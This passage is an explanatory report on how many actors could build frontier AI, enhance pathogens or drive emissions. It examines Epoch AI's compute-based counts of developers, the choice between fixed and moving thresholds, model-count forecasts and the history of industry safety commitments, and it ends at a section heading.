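# How many actors can build frontier AI, enhance pathogens or drive emissions

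## What is being counted and why the number matters

People who study global risks often try to count the companies, laboratories, states or individuals whose choices could cause or prevent a catastrophe. In artificial intelligence, the research organization Epoch AI lists 33 models from 12 developers that it estimates each took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. The newest date from mid-2025. In biology, the MIT biotechnologist Kevin Esvelt estimated that more than 5,000 people with doctorates could assemble most known viruses, in his December 2021 testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*. In climate policy, the British think tank InfluenceMap traced over half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024 to 32 companies, according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil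 Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*.

These three numbers count different things, so comparing them doesn't establish that AI has the fewest actors and biology by far the most, though that may be true. The 12 developers have each trained a very large model. Esvelt's 5,000 people are counted for what they might be able to do, and presumably almost none of them will ever do it. The 32 companies are the biggest producers of oil, gas and coal, and thousands of other producers are left out only because these 32 already account for more than half of the emissions total.

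### The argument from few actors

The counts matter because many writers on AI policy rely on the argument that a risk from a few actors is easier to reduce than a risk from many. With fewer actors, inspectors have fewer sites to watch, regulators can identify whom they regulate without a large staff, and negotiators have fewer parties to satisfy.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives one of the fuller versions of this argument. Training the largest models takes huge, visible data centers and a steady supply of advanced chips, so international governance can concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. There are even fewer suppliers at many steps in the AI supply chain, often one to three. Belfield compares them with the makers of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states, controls because it has both civilian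 and weapons uses. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. He therefore proposes institutions modeled on the nuclear ones, including an inspection agency and a treaty on chips. States would have a reason to accept oversight of their AI developers, because those that refused would not get the chips.

The number of actors also affects how easily a government can oversee them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the work of a few firms "relatively legible to the law", meaning that a government could oversee it soon, without first becoming much larger or more expert.

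*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also argues that watching the small group gives a state early warning, because a much wider range of people will soon have what only a few firms can build now.

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) considers how hard agreement would be, counting people instead of companies. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all run leading AI companies and say that AI poses a grave risk. Grace asks what exactly would stop them if they decided together to pause. She adds that the leader of China would also have to agree, and doesn't see why he couldn't be persuaded. She raises questions more than she proves that a pause is feasible, but her post shows how far the argument can go when only five people have to agree.

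*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate change, briefly compares the number of actors involved in climate change and AI. Climate has "billions of emitters", while AI has a handful of leading labs and "a dozen or two states that matter, at least for now". The essay says this difference might make AI the more tractable problem. It also quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research group, who say that controlling which systems developers build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

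Comparisons involving biology are usually about weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear arms control and finds few actors at the leading edge of AI. But the barriers to copying and deploying existing systems are lower and falling, which multiplies the number of actors who matter and makes coordination harder. Esvelt applied the same logic to viruses when he told Congress that the actors able to produce most viruses outnumber nuclear-armed states by hundreds to one. With nine such states, 5,000 people is a ratio of about 550 to one.

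He looked for a different step that involved fewer people, and found it in the research that tries to identify which viruses could cause a pandemic. Governments fund most of that work, and the United States funds the largest share. He argued that if the United States and its allies stopped funding it, others probably would not identify such viruses for some years.

Climate researchers have done something similar. In *Just 90 companies are accountable for more than 60 percent*, Drollette (2016) interviewed Richard Heede, who spent years tracing emissions back to the producers of the fuel. Heede said the decision-makers would fit on "a couple of Greyhound buses", although billions of people take part in the problem. A small count can therefore depend partly on which participants the researcher chose to count.

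Not everyone who compares these risks starts by counting actors. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, judges biological risk relatively tractable compared with AI because public health is a large, established field and experts disagree less about what would help. A count of actors alone would suggest that AI risk is the more tractable of the two.

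*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, dissents most plainly, arguing that there is no small set of companies to control "if one wants to limit consequential uses of AI". Models somewhat behind the best, many of them free to download, may be good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes. Others doubt that the group will stay small. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that a change in how developers improve their models could bring in many more companies, and *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that diminishing returns to scale could put leading capabilities within reach of actors with little money or hardware. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less useful if scaling stopped working or training became much cheaper.

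### Training compute and frontier models

To train an AI model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), based on the hardware and the length of the training run. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need about 665 years to do that much arithmetic, and 10,000 such chips running in parallel without pauses or delays would need a little over three weeks. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, its predecessor from 2019.

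A frontier model is one of the most capable, or most heavily trained, at a given date. Counting frontier models requires a threshold, which can be fixed or moving. Epoch AI's list uses a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a figure that also appears in the European Union's AI Act. A moving threshold follows the largest training run so far, for instance at one tenth of it.

The choice between a fixed and a moving threshold matters a good deal, because a count of everyone who has ever crossed a fixed threshold can only grow, while the group above a moving one can shrink. The largest estimate on Epoch AI's list is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok-3. GPT-4 has already dropped below the moving threshold, which is one tenth of that, or 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but it will always remain above the fixed one.

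### Rebuilt and enhanced pathogens

An enhanced pathogen is one that somebody has altered so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or escapes immunity. Rebuilding a natural pathogen from its known genetic sequence is different, because it copies something already known to work. Scientists have done this with poliovirus, the 1918 influenza strain and horsepox, according to 80,000 Hours.

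Enhancing a pathogen offers no such assurance. Esvelt describes it as "a full-scale and uncertain research project", and his 5,000 people are those who could copy a virus, not those who could engineer a worse one.

Gain-of-function research is the broader term, covering any work that gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it has nothing to do with pandemics, such as engineering viruses to deliver gene therapies. The controversy concerns a small part of the field, such as the experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between ferrets. Esvelt estimates that considerably less than 1% of virology consists of experiments that would show whether a virus can cause a pandemic.

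A list of high-containment laboratories is a poor guide to who enhances pathogens, because a laboratory's biosafety level describes its precautions and indicates little about its projects. The four levels run from BSL-1, for microbes that rarely harm healthy adults, to BSL-4, for agents such as Ebola virus. BSL-3 covers agents that can cause serious disease when people inhale them, such as the bacterium behind tuberculosis. A BSL-4 laboratory may do only diagnosis, while the ferret experiments took place in BSL-3 laboratories with extra safeguards.

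### Emissions where fuel burns and where it leaves the ground

National inventories count the carbon dioxide from a barrel of oil in the country where someone burns the fuel, while producer attribution assigns it to the company that extracted the oil. If Saudi Aramco pumps the oil and a driver in Madrid burns the fuel, the emissions count toward Spain's total under the first method and Aramco's under the second.

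InfluenceMap used the second method to reach its figure of 32 companies. Carbon Majors (2024), the launch report for the database behind that figure, counts emissions both from a company's own operations and from customers burning the products it sells. Heede, who built the original data set, told Drollette that he wanted producers to share responsibility but did not mean that consumers had none.

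The emissions attributed to the "billions of emitters" are thus largely the same ones attributed to the 32 companies. This weakens the contrast in *Notes from the other existential risk*, which compares the makers of AI with the users of fuel, even though AI also has a great many users. Counting makers in both cases would give 12 developers and 32 producers, which removes most of the gap.

### The four parts of a count

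Every count of actors has a unit, an act, a threshold and a date. The unit is what is counted, whether a person, team, laboratory, company or state. The act is what the actor has done or could do, the threshold is how much of it qualifies, and the date is when the count holds.

| Count | Unit | Act | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (from the list by Epoch AI) | AI developer | Has trained a publicly disclosed model | At least 10^25 FLOP | Mid-2025 |
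| Over 5,000 (Esvelt) | Person with a doctorate | Could assemble most known viruses | Enough skill and practice to succeed | December 2021 |
| 32 (Inside Climate News) | Company, private or state-owned | Produced fossil fuels or cement | The largest producers that together pass half of emissions | 2024 |

Changing any one part can change the answer. Esvelt says there may be about as many research technicians and students with the same skills as the doctorates he counted, so including them might double his figure. Changing the act being counted makes a much larger difference. In a single testimony, he said that no actors, as far as anyone knew, had access to a credible pandemic weapon in 2021, but that thousands were likely to acquire one in the near future.

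The AI figures have the same problem. Belfield gives 5 to 10 companies worldwide, while the Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives 5 to 10 in the United States alone. These figures more likely reflect different thresholds than a nearly all-American group of frontier developers, since Epoch AI's list includes developers from China, France and Saudi Arabia. The date of a count matters just as much. In September 2024, Belfield could treat 10^26 FLOP as larger than any training run yet, but within months Grok-3's training had used more than four times that much.

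For questions about future risk, it is often most useful to count capable actors, meaning those that could carry out a stated act within a stated time and with stated resources. None of the three headline figures quite measures that. The AI count leaves out companies that have the money and chips but have never trained a large model. Esvelt's figure comes closest because it concerns ability, but it sets no deadline. The climate figure does not measure ability, and a company could drop out of the 32 without cutting production if its larger rivals grew.

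## Counting AI developers by the compute they have used

Grouping the 33 models on Epoch AI's list by developer gives 12 developers, a count that is less sensitive to errors in the compute estimates than the number of models. OpenAI has eight models on the list, Google six and Anthropic five, so each would still count if Epoch AI had overestimated the compute used for one of its models. ByteDance, Huawei, NVIDIA and Saudi Aramco have one model each, so correcting a single estimate could remove any of them.

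### How Epoch AI looks for large models

Epoch AI searched the recent releases of leading laboratories, the top of benchmark leaderboards (public rankings of models by test score) and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It exhaustively searched the releases of seven companies it knew had enough hardware for very large training runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. It looked only briefly at other developers.

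Microsoft has no model on the list. Of the 12 developers that do, six were not among the seven companies. These six are Anthropic, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral, Saudi Aramco and Zhipu AI, the Chinese maker of the GLM models. So half of the count depends on the brief checks and the leaderboards.

On the main leaderboards, Epoch AI treated a model as a candidate if it scored at least as well as the weakest model known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP. For Chinese leaderboards, it used a slightly lower cutoff and considered every model that outscored models known to fall just below 10^25 FLOP. Both methods could miss a developer that used a lot of compute on a mediocre model.

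Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Users preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, and both companies had plenty of chips, so Epoch AI added both models to its list without a numerical estimate of their compute.

Rahman, Owen and You (2024) describe an earlier and broader Epoch AI search for models above 10^23 FLOP in *Tracking large-scale AI models*. They put AI keywords into search engines in 15 languages other than English and looked at the first 100 results for each. The Chinese searches were the most fruitful and found many large models that they hadn't known about. They found 81 models with confirmed compute and another 86 that might have qualified but whose makers had disclosed too little. They expected to have missed some, because sellers of business and security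 software rarely describe their models, and it is often unclear whether a company's chatbot runs on its own model or on one from OpenAI.

### Turning a training run into a number

Some developers simply report their training compute. Inflection did so for Inflection-2, at exactly 10^25 FLOP. For the rest, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of its database documentation, describes two main methods. The preferred one counts the operations from the size of the model and the amount of data:

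training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

Parameters are the model's internal numbers, and for a language model the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

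Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Solving the formula for the number of training tokens gives about 15.6 trillion, if each was used once. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and only those parameters count in the formula. A model can therefore have a very large total number of parameters and still fall well below the threshold.

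The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves, usually 30–50% for large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. OpenAI disclosed that a version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. A V100 can perform up to 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, so at 30% utilization the training used 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50% it would be 1.35 × 10^22, two-thirds more, which is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

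A few compute estimates are based on the cost of training. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided the known training cost by what a cloud company charges for chips. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI used that to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The top of the range is nine times the bottom, but the whole range is above the threshold.

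### Inferring compute from test scores

Developers often disclose neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it. Epoch AI then estimates the training compute from the model's test scores, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows, and finds the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score. The final estimate is the median across tests. Epoch AI used this method for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, among others.

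Developers learn to get better scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to old models would overestimate the compute used to train new ones. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. To test the method, it held back models whose compute it knew and estimated their compute from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

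Five of the seven test estimates were too high. Training Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the threshold. A Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. The method never put a model below the threshold when it belonged above it. Seven tests are very few, but overestimates are to be expected if the method mistakes efficient models for large ones, so it probably adds more models to the list wrongly than it leaves out.

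The count could also be too low. Epoch AI believes that another 22 models are below 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently rule out that they are above it. If all of them were above it, the list would grow from 33 models to 55. The number of developers would grow by less, because some already have a model on the list. For example, adding the video generator Seedance wouldn't change the number of developers, because its developer, ByteDance, is already counted. Adding Kling, another video generator, would make Kuaishou the thirteenth developer.

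### Twelve developers, seven or two

The count falls quickly as the threshold rises.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Developers with a numerical estimate at or above it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Anthropic, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Saudi Aramco, xAI, Zhipu AI | 12 |
| 2.2 × 10^25 | Anthropic, ByteDance, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | 7 |
| 4.6 × 10^25 (a tenth of Grok-3) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | 5 |
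| 10^26 | Anthropic, xAI | 2 |

A threshold of 2.2 × 10^25 allows for the average error in estimates inferred from test scores. Seven developers remain in the count even if their largest estimate is 2.2 times too high. But the threshold is strict for some of the five developers it excludes. Epoch AI rates its estimates for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 (1.8 × 10^25) and Huawei's Pangu Ultra (1.1 × 10^25) as high-precision, and neither came from test scores. Mistral, at 2.1 × 10^25, falls short by much less than the likely error.

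Keeping only high-precision estimates also leaves seven developers, but a different set: ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, NVIDIA, xAI and Zhipu AI. This excludes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI knows least about these three companies, which are the most important ones for the argument from few actors.

The count of two developers at 10^26 FLOP is weaker still. It rests on xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Opus 4 is a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range that reaches down to 5 × 10^25. Google and OpenAI are missing largely because eight of the 33 models, all theirs, have no numerical estimate. These include Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which were among the strongest models of their day. By mid-2025, only xAI had clearly trained at this scale, but as many as four companies may have.

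As of November 2026, the list still ended in mid-2025, so it omits any developers that have crossed 10^25 FLOP since then, and some very likely have. In September 2026, Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Adding Grok 4 doesn't change any row of the table, because xAI is already counted in all of them.

A newer disclosure casts some doubt on Anthropic's place in the bottom row. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic announced in December 2026 that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 FLOP and that many had used "considerably less". The figures include training after the main run. Another user replied that Anthropic was describing most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so its Mythos and Fable models may well have used more. Even so, if many of the 2026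 models stayed below 10^26, the estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for a model from 2025 looks rather high.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

More models exceed a fixed compute threshold every year as chips improve and budgets grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed such a threshold and compare the result with the number that will exceed a moving one.

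They began with the total amount of compute available for AI. They had two estimates of its yearly growth, 3.4-fold from one source and 6.3-fold from historical data. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight of the higher one, for an average of about 4.1-fold. Then they assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. The rest would go to running models, experiments and other work.

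Next, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 90% of all training compute. Those between a tenth and a hundredth of its size took about 9%. Earlier years looked similar, so they assumed that the pattern would continue. They also had to assume the largest run's share of the total, which they drew from a range of 5% to 50%. Finally, they filled each size band with randomly chosen models until its compute was used up, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

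The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in parentheses. The fixed-threshold columns are running totals, while the last column covers only models released that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | Released that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
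| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column barely changes, for reasons a rough calculation can illustrate. Suppose the largest run takes 16% of all training compute, which is near the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale. Suppose models within a factor of ten of it together take 90% and average 0.4 times its size. Then there are about 0.9 / (0.16 × 0.4), or 14, such models. The total amount of compute isn't in this formula, so it can grow a hundredfold without changing the answer, as long as the shares stay the same.

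The steady count of 14 to 16 follows mostly from the assumption that shares are steady. Shares varied more in the historical data, where the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. All four counts fall within the intervals that Kumar and Manning's method gives for those years, but the intervals are wide (5 to 35 for 2023), and the method used data from the same years. The 2024 data provided a better test because Kumar and Manning left it out when fitting. They estimated that there would be 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of that year, and Epoch AI's data shows 24, though they had set the size of the year's largest run to match what was known.

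The choice of threshold also depends on which danger is being measured. If a certain amount of compute makes a model dangerous, every model above that amount matters, and the threshold should be fixed. If the danger comes from abilities that nobody has yet seen or learned to defend against, the models nearest the largest run matter most, which favours a moving threshold. A regulator might also like a moving threshold because it would keep the regulator's workload roughly level. But a developer that fell below the threshold would still have its old model, and so would anybody who had downloaded a copy.

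Epoch AI uses another moving threshold, based on rank, in its wider database. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *AI models* defined frontier models as those in the top 10 by training compute when they were released. By October Epoch AI had changed this to the top 5. A rank is useful for tracking what the largest models are like, but not for measuring whether the field is growing or shrinking, because the top 5 will contain five models whether three companies can train at that scale or 30.

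### Why a count of models is not a count of developers

Kumar and Manning's forecasts count models and give no way to estimate the number of developers. The 12 developers on Epoch AI's list average 2.75 models each. At that rate, 165 models by the end of 2028 would mean 60 developers. But the same 12 could also produce all 165, at about 14 each, which is plausible for companies that release several models a year. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already account for 19 of the 33 models on the list.

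Kumar and Manning's calculation includes the number of developers as an assumption. If the largest run takes half of all training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it takes 5%, up to 20 can, assuming that each trains one such model. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to reach the largest scale, pointing to newcomers such as xAI, Inflection and Mistral, so they adjusted how they drew the largest run's share for 2025 to 2028. Citing their growing totals as evidence that the number of frontier developers will grow is therefore partly circular.

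Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has the same limitation and leaves forecasting the number of developers to future work. It also has a stricter rule for what counts as a separate model. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 count as one because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. This rule doesn't affect a count of developers, since both models have the same developer.

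### The forecasts and the record to late 2026

Epoch AI first projected the size of the largest training run from investment, hardware prices and the length of runs. It then distributed a projected number of models across smaller training runs according to the historical pattern. In its median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and the hardware for it costs $200 billion by 2030. Epoch AI lowered the cost estimate from $300 billion after finding that total power demand in 2030 would be unreasonably high.

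In Epoch AI's median scenario, about 10 notable models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A notable model is one that set a record, drew many citations or users, cost a great deal or was historically important for another reason. For 2027, a conservative scenario gives about 10 and an aggressive one about 80. Kumar and Manning's medians of 7 at the end of 2025 and 24 at the end of 2026 are quite close to Epoch AI's. But both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

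The two forecasts differ more on the number of models near the top. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the annual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run grows by 11% a year and reaches 11 by 2030. That implies six or seven in 2025, about half of Kumar and Manning's estimate of 14 and around the low end of their interval, 7 to 25.

The forecasts are harder to check against what developers have released than they should be, but they look reasonable at 10^25 FLOP. The number of models at that threshold rose from 4 at the end of 2023 to 24 a year later and 33 by mid-2025. If developers kept adding 20 a year after 2024, there would be 64 by the end of 2026, below Kumar and Manning's median of 77 but well within their interval. The figure of 64 is an extrapolation and can't replace a list of the models.

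Only Grok-3, Grok 4 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4 have published estimates above 10^26 FLOP, while the forecasts were for 20 to 30 models above that line by the end of 2026. Some of the missing models surely exist, since eight Google and OpenAI models from before mid-2025 alone have no estimate. But Anthropic's disclosure suggests that part of the gap is real. Anthropic is a leading developer, and most of the frontier models it released in 2026 would not count.

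The compute used in the largest known training run has also grown more slowly than 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would have risen from Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 to more than 5 × 10^27 by September 2026. Grok 4, still the largest known run that month, used about a tenth as much.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers a partial explanation. AI companies use a lot of their compute for experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long and expensive run. Grok 4's developers trained it on more data than any previous model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. This result gives companies less reason to make their next run as large as their chips allow.

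### Strong models below the threshold

DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, are not among the 12. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters on each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Each model took about a third of the compute needed to get on the list.

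Epoch AI (2026), in its report on the previous year, named DeepSeek-R1 among the Chinese models that were closing in on American frontier models released only months before. DeepSeek had also become efficient with compute. Its older model, DeepSeek-V2, took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but when Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from models' scores, V2 did as well as a model with 4.6 times the compute.

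On an index that combines many tests, Kimi K2 is level with the leading developers' small, cheap models rather than their best. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives it 140.4, compared with 140.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 140.7 for Grok-3 mini. These differences are tiny compared with the uncertainty in each score.

Training compute is an unreliable guide to capability even among models above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about half as much. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 140 on Anthropic's own capability index and GPT-4.5 scores 137, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report.

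Differences in efficiency are a more serious problem for a count of capable actors than errors in the compute estimates. Better data would move a few developers across the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but it would not add DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, whose compute is well known and below that level. Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP would include them, but it would also include developers of older, less efficient models that used the same compute and are much weaker.

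### Reasoning training and experiments

Developers train a large language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and this stage has traditionally used most of the compute. During reinforcement learning, which comes afterward, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get much of their ability from reinforcement learning.

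oaoage reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 are about equally good at predicting text, which suggests that their pretraining was about the same. On Anthropic's index, however, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, also nearly equal at predicting text, score 130, 133 and 140. A developer can thus improve a model a great deal without another large pretraining run, and could start from a model that someone else has pretrained and released.

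This stage is awkward to count. Epoch AI records the compute for fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, separately from the main figure. It also doesn't infer the compute of reasoning models from their scores, because these models use extra compute when answering and no longer fit the curve. It lists o1 and o3 because they are probably built on a model at least as good as GPT-4o, and because OpenAI had enough chips. This judgment is sensible, but it would be much harder to make about a company whose resources are less well known.

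A model's compute total excludes the compute its developer uses for experiments, although Kumar and Manning assume that most AI compute goes to experiments, running models and other such uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates all the compute a developer uses, including for research. It covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI chose these five beforehand, so the estimates can be used to rank them but not to count how many other developers use as much.

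### Undisclosed runs and other measures

A developer can also train a large model without announcing it. Rahman and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how many such models they had missed, and that identifying which organizations could build them was beyond the scope of their search.

Secrecy distorts a count more when the threshold moves with the largest run than when it is fixed. A company that hides a run above 10^25 FLOP lowers the count at that fixed threshold by at most one, but hiding the largest run makes the moving threshold too low for every developer. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, another LessWrong post, guesses that a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If so, the threshold at one tenth of the largest run would be 1.3 × 10^26 rather than 5 × 10^25, and most of the other models that Anthropic released in 2026 would fall below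 it. This is one commentator's guess, and nobody outside the company can check it without disclosure.

In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) asks AI companies to publish the training compute of every model, a figure they already have and could release immediately. This would settle most disputes over estimates, but a count based on compute could still miss developers who build capable models with less compute.

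In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity instead, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Unlike compute, it reflects improvements in efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who was unsure that perplexity was exactly right but thought it much better than compute alone because it captures those improvements.

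Perplexity also fails to measure reasoning, however. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own figures and pointed out that the measure does not account for reinforcement learning. Each company also measures its models with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies are improving but cannot tell which is ahead. Until the companies agree on a common test, nobody can set a perplexity threshold and count the developers that meet it.

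## Estimates from 2020 to 2026 of how many organizations train frontier models

People have been estimating the number of frontier developers since 2020, when OpenAI had a language model that nobody else had publicly matched. Few of the estimates use compute alone. Workshop participants guessed how soon rivals would catch up, governments collected signatures, and legislators combined compute with revenue. The estimates range from possibly zero to 16, and changes in the definition explain much of that range. Those from before 2025 are out of date because they describe a much smaller industry, though current law still uses some of their thresholds.

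### History: matching GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. That October, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss the model. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarized the meeting without naming the speakers. Few organizations had very large language models at the time, and some participants suggested that a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results. Participants wanted to use that time to develop norms for the others to follow.

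The workshop's estimated delay implies a count of one organization in October 2020 and at least two by the summer of 2021. Ben Cottier later studied the actual delay in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which he finished in late 2022. He found that it was either seven or 23 months, depending on what counts as catching up.

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by that December. The first successful replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the original. It scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, which Cottier considered just close enough to call it equally good. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to replicate GPT-3 but failed.

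The workshop participants were about right, judging by Gopher. But DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until December 2021, so outsiders couldn't count it for a year. Even a careful count in mid-2021 would have been too low, and a count today could also be too low if it misses unpublished models.

Cottier also built a database of "GPT-3-like" models, meaning language models that used all their parameters on every token and took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 or more (at least 10^23 FLOP). Besides OPT-175B, he found nine that their developers had not intended as replicas of GPT-3. He was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company that did machine learning research and had more than $10 million, sometimes working with a university or a state body.

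He also estimated that, by 2022, only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the talent and hardware to repeat GPT-3 with about $2 million for compute. With about $10 million, more organizations could have done it, because they could afford more mistakes and would need only about four people with some experience of large models.

The threshold of 10^23 FLOP soon stopped distinguishing the leaders. By April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had found 81 models confirmed to be above it. In the European Union, a model now starts to count as general-purpose at roughly this level, according to *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, a memo by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

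### History: the companies that signed, 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024, for a total of 16.

Sixteen companies also signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of them made both sets of commitments. The other seven were xAI, Mistral of France, Zhipu AI of China, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Together the two lists name 23 companies. Four more later joined the Seoul commitments.

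These lists record which companies governments approached and which were willing to sign. Eight of the 16 original signatories in Seoul are among the 12 developers that Epoch AI found had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. The other eight include Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, which had plenty of money but no model on Epoch AI's list. The four developers on Epoch AI's list that did not sign in Seoul are ByteDance, Huawei, NVIDIA and Saudi Aramco, though NVIDIA signed later.

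Signing also didn't show that a company would keep training large models. Two months before the Seoul summit, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff. Inflection signed anyway, and it remains on Epoch AI's list because of a model from 2023.

### History: "between zero and 15 companies"

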